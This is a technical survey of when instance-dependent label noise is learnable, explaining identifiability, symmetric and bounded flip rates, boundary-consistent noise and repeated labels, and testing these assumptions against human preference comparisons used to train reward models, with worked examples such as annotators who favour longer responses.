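# Assumptions that make instance-dependent label noise learnable, and whether human preference comparisons meet them

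## Label noise that depends on the example, and why one label each is not enough

Label noise is error in the labels a machine-learning model learns from. For example, a radiologist may misread a scan or a crowdworker may click the wrong button, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the wrong label from a right one. The theory was developed mainly for classification, where each example belongs to one of a few classes. It now matters for language models too, because developers train them partly on human choices. A person reads a *comparison*, which consists of a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better response. The *recorded label*, which is the choice saved in the file, can differ from the *true preference*, or clean label, which is the choice the developers want to capture.

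How often the recorded label differs from the true one usually depends on what the person was judging. With only one recorded label per example, nobody can work out both the error rates and the true labels, however many examples are collected. Researchers have proposed various extra assumptions to get around this, most of them designed for images and other ordinary classification tasks. It is unclear which of them suit people comparing two pieces of text.

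### From uniform flips to flips that vary with the example

In the simplest kind of label noise, every label flips with the same probability, say 10%. Class-dependent noise lets the probability vary with the true label, so a radiologist might miss 20% of tumours but wrongly flag 5% of healthy scans. Instance-dependent noise lets it vary with the example as well, since a radiologist is more likely to miss a faint tumour than a large one.

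The transition matrix T(x) gives the probability of each recorded label given each true label for example x. With K classes, it has K² entries. Under class-dependent noise these entries are constants shared by the whole dataset, but under instance-dependent noise each one is a function of the example, as *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out. For an image dataset, each function may take tens of thousands of inputs or more.

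*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) describes class-dependent noise as the standard assumption, and as effective in practice even where the noise may vary between examples. The assumption looks weaker for preference data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that noise in this data is instance-dependent because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Statistical evidence from human-labelled images also suggests that label noise is instance-dependent.

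### One observed number, three unknowns

For a comparison x between responses A and B, let η(x) be the probability that A is truly preferred, and η̃(x) the probability that A is recorded as preferred. Two flip rates connect them: ρ_A(x), the probability of recording B when A is truly preferred, and ρ_B(x), the probability of recording A when B is truly preferred.

An "A" can get into the file in two ways. Either A is truly preferred and the label survives, which has probability (1 − ρ_A)η, or B is truly preferred and the label flips, which has probability ρ_B(1 − η). Adding them gives

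η̃(x) = (1 − ρ_A(x)) η(x) + ρ_B(x) (1 − η(x)).

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, state this identity for arbitrary flip rates and turn it round:

η(x) = (η̃(x) − ρ_B(x)) / (1 − ρ_A(x) − ρ_B(x)).

The second formula requires ρ_A + ρ_B to be less than 1. If the two rates add up to 1, then η̃ equals ρ_B whatever η is, so the label carries no information about η.

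A learner can infer only η̃ from the recorded labels. Each label is a single A or B, so the learner has to estimate the probability behind it by pooling similar examples. Even with a perfect estimate of η̃, the learner has one equation with three unknowns.

*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives a small numerical example. If A is certainly the true label (η = 1) and both flip rates are 0.3, then η̃ = 0.7. If instead η = 0.7, with ρ_A = 0.1 and ρ_B = 0.233, the identity gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3, which is again 0.7. A quantity is *identifiable* if the distribution of the observations, known exactly from unlimited data, determines it uniquely. Here η is not identifiable, because two different values of η give the same distribution of observed labels.

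In both of those cases, A is the more likely true label. But if η = 0.4, ρ_A = 0 and ρ_B = 0.5, then η̃ is again 0.7, even though B is now the more likely true label. A 70–30 split in the recorded labels therefore doesn't determine which true label is more likely.

Adding classes does not make the true-label probabilities identifiable. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives a three-class example in which true-label probabilities of roughly 0.18, 0.59 and 0.23 produce the same distribution of observed labels as 0.13, 0.70 and 0.17, because each set is paired with a different transition matrix.

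The learner needs something beyond one label per example. One option is an *anchor point*, an example whose true label is practically certain. If η = 1, then η̃ = 1 − ρ_A, so the learner can get ρ_A from η̃. Another is to collect several labels for the same example, since Liu and colleagues proved that three are enough if they are independent and informative. A third is to make an assumption about how the noise rates behave. Because T(x) is unidentifiable, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) assume in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that similar examples have similar matrices. For the same reason, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) add a small set of clean labels in *CleanRM*, which trains on feedback about single responses, such as clicks and likes.

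### Four goals that "learnable" can mean

A proof that noisy labels are learnable may show that we can recover the flip rates, the value of η, the more likely label, or the correct ordering of examples by η. An assumption can be enough to recover one of these but not another.

The flip rates are the hardest target. Correcting a training objective for noise requires them, and so does auditing annotators. Once a learner has both rates, the inverted identity gives η as well. But knowing η and η̃ is not enough to determine the rates, because that leaves one equation with two unknowns.

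The value of η matters to anyone who needs to know how strong a preference is. For instance, a developer might want to keep only comparisons where η exceeds 0.8.

For many purposes the more likely label is enough, and that means knowing only whether η lies above or below one half. Here a single assumption does a great deal. Under *symmetric flips*, where ρ_A(x) and ρ_B(x) share a common value ρ(x) in every comparison, the identity becomes

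η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x)) (η(x) − ½).

As long as ρ(x) stays below one half, η and η̃ fall on the same side of one half, so a learner can follow the recorded majority without knowing the flip rate. But η̃ does not determine η, since an η̃ of 0.7 fits any η from 0.7 to 1. Menon and colleagues also show that no threshold other than one half can be used without knowing the flip rate. Testing whether η exceeds 0.8 requires a cut-off on the recorded data of 0.68 if the flip rate is 0.2 and 0.74 if it is 0.1, so a developer who filters by strength of preference needs to know the flip rate.

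Label noise that depends on the example can reverse the order of two comparisons' probabilities even when the more likely label stays correct for both. Suppose one comparison has η = 0.9 and a symmetric flip rate of 0.4, and another has η = 0.7 and a flip rate of 0.1. Their recorded probabilities are 0.58 and 0.66. Both are still above 0.5, but the second is now higher than the first.

Constant, class-dependent rates, by contrast, make η̃ an increasing linear function of η, so they always preserve the order of examples but move the point where η̃ crosses one half. With ρ_A = 0 and ρ_B = 0.4 everywhere, an example with η = 0.3 has η̃ = 0.58, which is on the wrong side of one half. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates*, proved that even when the learner knows how common each true class is, unknown constant rates leave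 the more likely label unidentified unless there are exactly two classes and they are equally common. In that case the learner can compare η̃(x) with the overall share of recorded A's instead of with one half. In their simulation with a 35–65 class split, a classifier based on this comparison still performed worse than one trained on true labels, even with large samples.

### What changes when the labels are comparisons

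The letters A and B in a comparison only indicate which response came first, whereas "cat" and "dog" in an image dataset have meanings of their own. If position does not sway the annotator, swapping the responses changes η to 1 − η and exchanges ρ_A and ρ_B.

Class-dependent noise therefore almost disappears as a separate category. If ρ_A and ρ_B are constants and swapping the responses exchanges them, they must be equal, so the noise is uniform flips. The two constant rates could differ only if annotators had a positional habit, such as favouring the response on the left. Even that habit is manageable, because shuffling the responses makes A and B equally common as true labels, so comparisons meet Bakshi and Maity's balance condition by design. Their other condition, that the rates are the same for every example, is in doubt.

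Apart from position effects, differences between the two rates within a comparison come from the responses themselves. Suppose annotators favour longer responses and A is longer. They seldom choose wrongly when A is truly better, so ρ_A is small, but they often record A when B is truly better, so ρ_B is large.

Some methods assume symmetric flips, which rule this pattern out. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each comparison its own flip probability and predict it from features such as the average length of the responses and the absolute difference between their lengths. They chose features that stay the same when the responses are swapped. Their model can therefore represent more errors on long pairs, or on pairs of very unequal length, but not errors that lean towards the longer response.

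Developers mostly use comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives each response a score. The link from scores to choices is usually the *Bradley-Terry model*, published in 1952 and long familiar from the ranking of sports teams. It sets the log-odds of preferring A equal to the difference between the two scores:

η(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the gap, and adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

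Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, since its job is to help pick good ones. Ranking two responses to the same prompt requires only the sign of the gap between their rewards, which is equivalent to knowing which label is more likely. Ordering comparisons by η also requires knowing which gaps are wider.

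### Randomness inside the Bradley-Terry model, and error on top of it

Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels are random even when nobody makes a mistake. If two responses' scores differ by 1, the lower-scoring one wins 27% of the time. Sun and colleagues describe one case in which a randomly drawn annotator adds a private bias to each response's score and chooses the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula results. They note that the same formula also follows from fixed scores and chance in each judgement.

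Flip rates describe uncertainty beyond what η already contains, and Menon and colleagues reserve the word "noise" for this additional uncertainty. Xu and colleagues likewise separate two stages. People first choose according to Bradley-Terry, and then distraction or deliberate tampering reverses some of the results.

Other authors use "noise" more loosely. In a robustness test, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model and reports that 33.6% of them differ from their noiseless counterparts. The paper calls this preference noise, although both flip rates in the notation above are zero throughout. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates a noise ratio of 38.97% for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons. That figure means little as a flip rate unless the ordinary variation in choices is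 removed first.

We can tell the two apart from data if the additional error rate is the same for every comparison. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which studies language models as the choosers, assumes that a chooser tosses a fair coin with probability α and otherwise follows Bradley-Terry. The chance of picking A is then α/2 plus (1 − α) times the Bradley-Terry probability, which is equivalent to symmetric flips at a rate of α/2. A constant α is detectable because a response wins at least α/2 of the time, however much worse it is than the alternative.

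If the flip rate can vary between comparisons, it no longer leaves a trace. An η̃ of 0.7 could come from a gap of 0.85 and no error, or from a gap of 2 and a flip rate of about 0.24. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) face this problem in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, where they attach a separate reliability weight to every comparison. They concede that the weights alone saturate the model, leaving it enough freedom to fit the labels in many ways.

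They also calculate how much a single label could reveal if the true scores were known. When a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, the best possible test for a flip errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the gap between the two scores. For a gap of 2, that is 12%. Gaps of about log n are enough to find every flip among n comparisons, but recovery fails if a fixed share of the gaps stays bounded as n grows. For 100,000 comparisons, log n is about 11.5. Few pairs of plausible answers have a gap that large, since the lower-scoring answer would win only about once in 100,000 tries.

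### Whose preference counts as true

All of this assumes that there is a true preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual abstraction as a stable probability that one response is preferred, with disagreement between annotators treated as noise around it. An image label can often be checked against a fact, such as whether the animal is a cat. But when two answers to a question are both acceptable, someone has to decide what the label should record, and there are at least three options.

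One is an expert's considered judgement. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes a version of it called "extension", in which annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them whenever they disagree. His main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Where the question is factual, a specialist can fill the designers' role.

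The target could also be the majority view of some population. Annotators are then a sample of that population, and they either provide evidence of what the community thinks or, in the model Coyne calls "authority", act as its representatives. An annotator who disagrees with the majority gives a label that differs from the target, even though they have made no mistake. Coyne therefore recommends that designers who want to know the community's view keep the share of votes, not just the winner.

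The last is the annotator's own judgement on reflection. A label is wrong only if the person who gave it would choose differently with more time and attention, so a slip of the hand counts as an error but an unusual taste does not. This assumes that annotators have a preference to begin with, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that they always do. They distinguish genuine preferences from ones that people construct on the spot and from answers that reflect no preference. In their view, someone who would choose A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be defensible. Someone with no view has no true label to flip, so a flip rate for that person is meaningless. The distinction matters in practice. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6%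 of prompts.

The three readings sometimes agree. Pan and colleagues describe a request to reschedule something for 10 AM, to which one response wrongly gives 2 PM. That response is not the better one under any of the readings. They also describe a pair in which one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy, and write that annotators may choose the empathetic one even when the true preference favours the practical one. They stipulate that preference without explaining why the practical response should be the truly preferred one.

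*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies disagreement in two datasets of human preferences. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Response A lists factors to consider in 356 words, while Response B explains in 53 words that it depends on the person. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of annotators prefer the long answer and 30% prefer the short one, that all of them would stand by their choice, and that the developer's expert thinks the short one is better. An annotator from the larger group labels the pair and records A.

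| Reading of "true preference" | η | Flip rates | The recorded A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's considered judgement | 0 | ρ_B = 0.7 | an error |
| Majority of the population | 1 | ρ_A = 0.3 | correct |
| Annotator's own judgement on reflection | 0.7 | both 0 | correct |

Every row gives η̃ = 0.7, so the data cannot distinguish between them. This is the same non-identifiability that Liu and colleagues describe, except that here no hidden fact determines which row is correct, and the developer has to choose one. If the annotator had clicked A in haste and would choose B on a second look, the same label would match the majority's preference but not the annotator's own.

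The choice of true label also determines which assumptions can hold. If the true label is the majority's preference, the flip rate is the share of annotators in the minority, which can never exceed one half. If it is the expert's judgment, most of the labels for this comparison are wrong, and collecting more from the same people would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Such cases are probably common, since Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements they examined came from vague prompts or individual taste in things like length and level of detail, rather than from annotators' mistakes.

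## Proofs that limit how often labels flip, and where

The simplest assumptions set the two flip rates equal, cap them, or require errors to cluster where the preference is close. With these assumptions, a learner needs only one recorded label per comparison, but it usually recovers just the more likely label or the order of comparisons by η.

### Equal flip rates below one half

When label flips are symmetric and have a probability below one half, the label more likely to be recorded is also the more likely true label. A learner predicting that label from limited data still gets some comparisons wrong, and Menon and colleagues bound how much those mistakes can increase its error on the true labels.

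They measure the cost as *regret*, which is a classifier's error rate minus the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. Predicting the less likely label for comparison x adds |2η − 1| to the error rate on true preferences, but only |2η̃ − 1| to the error rate on recorded labels. Under symmetric flips the second number is 1 − 2ρ(x) times the first. If η = 0.9 and ρ = 0.4, for example, then η̃ = 0.58, so a wrong prediction costs 0.8 in reality and only 0.16 on the recorded data. Averaging over comparisons and assuming the highest flip rate throughout gives

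regret on true preferences ≤ regret on recorded labels / (1 − 2ρ_max),

where ρ_max is the highest flip rate of any comparison. Mistakes can cost up to 2.5 times as much as they appear to when ρ_max is 0.3, 5 times as much when it is 0.4, and 50 times as much when it is 0.49. The bound is pessimistic if only a few comparisons have flip rates near the maximum.

The recorded data lead to the right classifier only if the model is flexible enough to represent the right choice for every comparison. A more limited model has to accept errors on some comparisons to avoid them on others, and noise changes how much each error counts. A comparison with a flip rate of 0.4 counts for only a fifth as much in the recorded error as in the true error. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio, who showed that even uniform flips can reduce linear classifiers trained with common convex losses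 to something like random guessing.

Recovering the strength of a preference still requires the flip rate. Menon and colleagues' Proposition 5 gives the exact cut-off for any threshold t:

η(x) > t exactly when η̃(x) > t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t).

The best threshold for performance measures such as the F-score is usually not one half, so anyone using them faces the same difficulty as a developer who wants only strong preferences.

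A limit on the flip rate ρ narrows the range of possible values for η. If ρ is at most 0.2 and η̃ is 0.7, η lies between 0.7 and about 0.83. A developer looking for comparisons with η above 0.8 can safely keep those with η̃ above 0.8 and discard those with η̃ below 0.68, but cannot tell which of the ones in between qualify.

In a reward model, symmetric flips show up as compressed scores. The better response still comes out ahead, but by less than it should.

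Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand (2026), in *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction*, argue that researchers have underused symmetric flips. They adjust the training loss for each example's flip rate, so that minimising the loss on noisy labels also minimises the error on true ones. Because symmetric flips are equally likely in either direction, they need to estimate only one number per example instead of a matrix. They report that the method generalises well on image, audio and tabular data, with both neural networks and gradient-boosted models.

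Menon and colleagues give a general formula that shows how such a correction can work. Let ℓ_A and ℓ_B be the ordinary losses for labels A and B. When the recorded label is A, and flips are symmetric, the corrected loss is

((1 − ρ) ℓ_A − ρ ℓ_B) / (1 − 2ρ).

The formula for a recorded B swaps ℓ_A and ℓ_B. If A is truly preferred, the average of the two corrected losses, weighted by how often each label is recorded, is exactly ℓ_A. The correction depends on a good estimate of ρ(x), which cannot be obtained from the recorded labels alone.

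### What unequal rates do to the majority

Symmetry matters more here than the size of the rates. Setting η̃ to one half in the basic identity and solving for η gives the point where the recorded majority switches from B to A:

η = (½ − ρ_B) / (1 − ρ_A − ρ_B).

This equals one half only if ρ_A = ρ_B. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove the equivalent result for any number of classes. Noise preserves the most likely label for all true-label probabilities only if it spreads its errors evenly over the wrong labels and leaves the right label more likely than any one of them. With two classes, both labels must flip at the same rate, and that rate must be below one half.

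Consider again annotators who favour longer responses, with A as the longer one, and let ρ_A be 0.05 and ρ_B be 0.35. These rates are invented; measurements of the errors people make on long responses come later. The identity gives

η̃ = 0.95η + 0.35(1 − η) = 0.35 + 0.6η,

which exceeds one half whenever η exceeds 0.25.

| η | η̃ | More likely true label | Recorded majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | B | B |
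| 0.2 | 0.47 | B | B |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | B | A |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | B | A |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | A | A |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | A | A |

A learner that follows the recorded majority gets every comparison with η between 0.25 and 0.5 backwards, and more data only raises its confidence in the wrong answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the shorter response must score about 1.1 higher than the longer one to win the recorded majority. Shuffling the order of the responses does not help, because the bias favors the longer response in either position.

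If η were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quarter of all comparisons would fall in this band. Getting them all wrong would raise the error rate by only about 6 percentage points, because these preferences are fairly weak. But every mistake would favour length, so a reward model would learn to favour length as a general rule.

The two flip rates in this example add up to 0.4, so they meet a common minimum condition for instance-dependent noise, which is that the sum be below 1. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) adopts this condition. It ensures that the labels carry some information, but not that one half is the right cut-off for η̃. Here the right cut-off is 0.65 when A is longer and 0.35 when B is longer, and finding those numbers requires the flip rates.

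### A cap on each rate

Bounded noise lets the two labels flip at different rates, as long as neither rate exceeds a cap b that is below one half. The recorded majority is most misleading when one rate is zero and the other is b. Even then, it is right whenever the more likely label has a true probability above 1/(2(1 − b)), which is 0.625 for a cap of 0.2 and 0.83 for a cap of 0.4. Under Bradley-Terry, this guarantee requires the two scores to differ by more than −ln(1 − 2b), or about 0.5 and 1.6 for those caps. When the preference is weaker than that, the recorded majority can be wrong.

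How believable a cap is depends on what counts as the true preference. In the earlier necklace example, a cap below one half can hold if the majority's preference counts as true, but not if the expert's judgement does.

The learner can estimate η̃ but not η, so it needs a test based on η̃. In *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017), Cheng, Liu, Ramamohanarao and Tao supply one. To see how it works, suppose A is not the more likely label, so η is at most one half. The recorded probability of A is then highest when no true A gets lost, which means ρ_A = 0. In that case

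η̃ = ρ_B + (1 − ρ_B)η ≤ ρ_B + (1 − ρ_B)/2 = (1 + ρ_B)/2.

If η̃ is above (1 + the limit on ρ_B)/2, the supposition must be false, so A is the more likely true label. By the same reasoning, B is the more likely true label if η̃ is below (1 − the limit on ρ_A)/2. With a limit of 0.4 on both rates, the cut-offs are 0.7 and 0.3. They cannot be improved without further information, because η = 0.5, ρ_A = 0 and ρ_B = 0.4 give an η̃ of exactly 0.7.

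Cheng and his co-authors call an example *distilled* if its label matches the more likely true label. When a comparison passes the test, the learner can replace its recorded label with the inferred one and train on the result. *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) starts with this step, then trains a network to learn how the more likely labels turn into recorded ones. The user has to supply the limit on the flip rates and can't confirm it from the recorded labels.

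Training on distilled examples provably leads to the best classifier if they cover the same range of examples as the full dataset. The test alone cannot guarantee this coverage because it uses only η̃(x). A comparison whose η̃ falls between the cut-offs never passes, however many similar comparisons the developer collects. Even some clear preferences fail. If η = 1 and ρ_A = 0.35, then η̃ is 0.65, below the 0.7 cut-off that a limit of 0.4 requires. Im and Grigas (2023) note in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that Cheng and his co-authors also use examples that human experts have cleaned.

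Coverage can fail badly with the length-biased annotators. Suppose a developer correctly assumes that neither flip rate exceeds 0.35. The test then certifies A when η̃ is above 0.675 and B when it is below 0.325. But when A is the longer response, η̃ never falls below 0.35, so the test can never certify the shorter one. All the distilled labels are correct, but they all favor the longer response, so a model could fit them perfectly by measuring length. Setting separate limits for longer and shorter responses would fix this, but the developer would already have to know about the bias.

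*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) sets out two related limits that have older names in learning theory. Under Massart noise, each example has its own bounded flip rate. Under Tsybakov noise, the rate may approach one half, as long as few examples have rates near one half. Both are usually stated with a single rate per example, so neither describes annotators who favour one response.

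### Errors that cluster near ties

Boundary-consistent noise limits where errors occur. Menon and colleagues consider it reasonable for human annotation because people should make more mistakes on harder examples, an expectation that a later section checks against observed errors on near ties. Besides requiring ρ_A + ρ_B to stay below 1, they impose three conditions:

a) Some score puts the examples in order of η, and both flip rates depend on the example only through that score.

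b) As the score rises, each flip rate rises or stays level until η reaches one half, then falls or stays level.

c) The difference ρ_A − ρ_B never increases as the score rises.

Under these conditions, if one example has a higher η than another, it also has a higher η̃. The simplest case is symmetric flips, where η̃ − ½ equals (1 − 2ρ) times (η − ½). As η moves away from ½, the second factor grows in magnitude, and the first cannot shrink because flips become rarer or stay equally common. Condition (b) rules out the earlier example in which the stronger preference had the higher flip rate and the order reversed.

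Condition (c) matters only when the error rates on true A's and true B's differ. Menon and colleagues construct a case that meets the other two conditions, but in which the errors still change the order of the comparisons. Annotators always label true A's correctly. When η is at most one half, they record a true B as A with some fixed probability, say 0.4, and when η is above one half they make no errors. A comparison with η = 0.45 then has η̃ = 0.67, while one with η = 0.55 has η̃ = 0.55. The errors push comparisons just below the tie past those just above it. Condition (c) excludes this by requiring that the error rate on true A's does not rise relative to the error rate on true B's as A becomes the stronger favourite. If the annotators in this example mislabelled true A's instead of true B's, the order would be preserved.

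Limited data again introduce some error. Menon and colleagues measure how often a classifier ranks a random example labelled B above a random example labelled A. The classifier's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible ranking on this measure. When responses are shuffled so that A and B are equally common, regret on the true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) times regret on the recorded labels, where ρ_max is half the largest value of ρ_A + ρ_B. A developer could therefore use η̃ to find the clearest fifth of the comparisons, but could not tell whether η exceeds 0.8 in all of them.

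In ordinary classification, noise can preserve the order of examples without preserving which label is more likely. Constant class-dependent rates, for example, satisfy all three conditions but can move an example's label probability across one half. Comparisons are different because the two responses can be swapped. Suppose position does not affect annotators' choices, and A is truly preferred with probability 0.6. Swapping the responses gives a comparison with η = 0.4. If noise preserves the order, the original comparison must have a higher η̃ than the swapped one. The two values of η̃ add up to 1, so the original's must be above one half. Boundary-consistent noise therefore preserves the more likely label in comparisons as well as the order, even if ρ_A and ρ_B differ.

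The length bias described above therefore cannot be boundary-consistent. When A is longer and η is 0.4, η̃ is 0.59. Swapping the responses gives η = 0.6 and η̃ = 0.41, so the comparison with the higher η has the lower η̃. The bias breaks condition (a) because the flip rates depend on which response is longer, and that can differ between two comparisons with the same η.

### Learning the order with Isotron

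An ordering theorem is useful only if a learner can estimate η̃ well enough to apply it. Menon and colleagues estimate it with *Isotron*, an algorithm that Kalai and Sastry published in 2009. Isotron assumes that η is an increasing function of a weighted sum of the example's features, as in logistic regression, but the function can have any increasing shape that is not too steep. For a comparison, the features could be the differences between the two responses' features.

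If the noise is boundary-consistent with respect to the same weighted sum, and the flip rates change gradually along it, then η̃ also increases with that sum. The noise changes the shape of the curve but not the weights, so a learner can fit the weights and an arbitrary increasing curve to the recorded labels without knowing either flip rate.

Isotron alternates between fitting the curve and adjusting the weights. To fit the curve, it computes each example's weighted sum, sorts the examples by that sum, and finds the non-decreasing curve closest to their labels. Suppose five sorted examples have the labels B, A, B, A, A, written as 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third labels are in the wrong order for a rising curve, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, giving 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the remaining differences between the labels and the curve, and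 repeats both steps.

With enough data, a variant of Isotron that also limits the curve's steepness ranks examples by true preference as well as possible. If flips are symmetric, thresholding its estimate of η̃ at one half also gives the best classifier. Halving the bound on the squared error takes about eight times as much data. In tests on handwritten digits with deliberately added label errors, Isotron did better than a standard linear method at the higher noise levels.

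Sometimes the fitted curve even reveals the flip rates. If flips are symmetric and the developer already knows the noiseless curve u, then at any score where u is not one half

ρ = (η̃ − u) / (1 − 2u).

This works, for instance, when the true classes are known to be perfectly separable, so u jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. Where u = 0, any recorded A is an error, so the height of the fitted curve is the flip rate.

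### How much signal the recorded labels keep

Each of these assumptions protects the majority on some comparisons and may leave others exposed. Zhu and colleagues measure this comparison by comparison, with a quantity they call *relative signal strength*. For two classes it is

M(x) = (η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½),

or zero if that ratio is negative. It is infinite when η is exactly one half, because neither prediction is then a mistake. Under symmetric flips, M(x) is simply 1 − 2ρ(x). Wherever the recorded majority is wrong, M(x) is zero. In the length example it is 0.9 at η = 1, zero throughout the band from 0.25 to 0.5, and only 0.1 at η = 0.2, where the recorded majority is right by a narrow margin.

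Suppose M(x) is above some level κ for all but a share ε of the comparisons. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that ignores the noise and picks, from a class of models, the one that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its expected regret is at most

ε + (1/κ) √(V/n),

where n is the number of labels and V measures how flexible the class of models is. The class has to include the classifier that always predicts the recorded majority.

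To prove this, Zhu and colleagues treat the two groups of comparisons separately. In the small group with weak signal, they assume the worst case, a regret of 1 per comparison, which adds at most ε to the total. In the rest, a mistake adds at most 1/κ times as much regret on true preferences as it does on recorded labels. Regret on recorded labels shrinks as data accumulate, as in any classification problem. If flips are symmetric, ε can be zero and 1/κ is essentially Menon and colleagues' factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ_max).

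No other method can do much better in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any learner there is some problem with the same ε and κ on which its expected regret is at least about ε/2 + 1/(κ√n). Their construction places a share ε of the examples at a point where the recorded label is always A. The true label there is either always A or always B, and the data look identical in both cases, so any guess is wrong in one of them. The upper bound has ε rather than ε/2 because a learner that always follows the recorded majority can be wrong on the entire group. Guessing at random on that group would be wrong only half the time, but the learner would have to know which examples are in it.

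The bound also counts comparisons where the recorded majority is right but the signal is weak, although enough data would eventually settle those. A second theorem assumes that such comparisons become increasingly rare as the signal approaches zero. With unlimited data, the bound then falls to exactly the share of comparisons whose recorded majority is wrong, but it falls more slowly. If the share with weak signal shrinks in proportion to the signal, halving the rest of the bound takes sixteen times as much data, rather than four.

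Im and Grigas had already reached a similar conclusion with a cruder measure, ρ, which is the largest value of ρ_A + ρ_B. They show that, with enough data, a model trained on noisy labels has an error rate at most 3ρ above that of the best model in its class. In the worst case, every method that uses only noisy labels has a regret of at least ρ/16.

Their lower bound holds even when both labels have anchor points. They use three kinds of example: one that is certainly A, one that is certainly B, and an uncertain one in between. Suppose ρ = 0.4. In one version, the uncertain example has η = 0.625, and annotators label a fifth of the true A's as B. In the other, it has η = 0.375, and they label a fifth of the true B's as A. Both versions give η̃ = 0.5. The anchor points give some information about the flip rates at the certain examples, but none about those at the uncertain one.

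The two analyses differ most when noise is frequent but harmless. If both flip rates are 0.2 everywhere, Im and Grigas's upper bound is 1.2, which is higher than any possible error rate. In the same case, relative signal strength is 0.6 for every comparison except exact ties, so Zhu and colleagues' bound falls to zero as data accumulate. This is consistent with the lower bound of ρ/16, which applies to the worst arrangement of unequal flip rates.

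Human labelling errors on photographs may seldom change which label is most likely. Zhu and colleagues studied the noisiest labels in CIFAR-10N, a set of small images that people sorted into ten categories. They estimated η and η̃ by training one linear classifier on the clean labels and another on the noisy ones. Although 40% of the noisy labels were wrong, they conjecture that the most likely label was wrong for no more than 4% of the images. Most photographs show one recognisable thing, and Zhu and colleagues prove that when the true label is certain, the most likely label stays correct as long as each wrong label is less likely than the right one. With two classes, this only requires both flip rates to be below one half. The length-biased annotators meet that condition, but their majority still goes wrong because many preferences are far from certain.

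Ignoring the noise also does not mean fitting a large neural network to every recorded label. Such a network can memorise individual errors, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that methods designed for noisy labels often outperform it. They recommend learning features without labels, then training a simple classifier on those features.

Near-optimality in the worst case does not help much if a developer's annotators favour length. For example, the longer response might win 59% of the recorded choices in a comparison. Perhaps only 40% of people truly prefer it, and the labels flip at a rate of 0.05 for those people and 0.35 for everyone else. Or perhaps 59% truly prefer it and nobody made a mistake. Following the majority is wrong in the first case, and correcting for length is wrong in the second. The recorded labels are the same in both, so a learner with no other information cannot tell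 them apart and risks being wrong either way. A developer who knows that the annotators are biased can do better by correcting for the bias. Neither lower bound rules this out, since both apply only to learners without such knowledge.

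## Proofs that use repeated labels, trusted labels or annotator confidence

A developer who cannot tell from one label per comparison whether annotators favour length can collect more labels for the same comparisons, a *trusted subset* (a small set of comparisons whose labels the developer takes to be correct), or each annotator's estimate of how likely their label is to be right. Any of these can reveal the flip rates, but only under conditions that preference data may not meet.

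### Three labels for the same comparison

Liu and colleagues proved that three labels are necessary and sufficient to identify T(x). The labels must have the same flip rates and be independent once x and the true label are fixed, so that one annotator's mistake does not make another's more likely. They must also be informative, which for comparisons means that ρ_A + ρ_B does not equal 1.

Suppose A is truly preferred 60% of the time, and annotators record A with probability 0.8 when A is truly preferred and 0.3 when B is. The chances that one, two and three labels all say A are

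m₁ = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

m₂ = 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.42

m₃ = 0.6 × 0.8³ + 0.4 × 0.3³ = 0.318.

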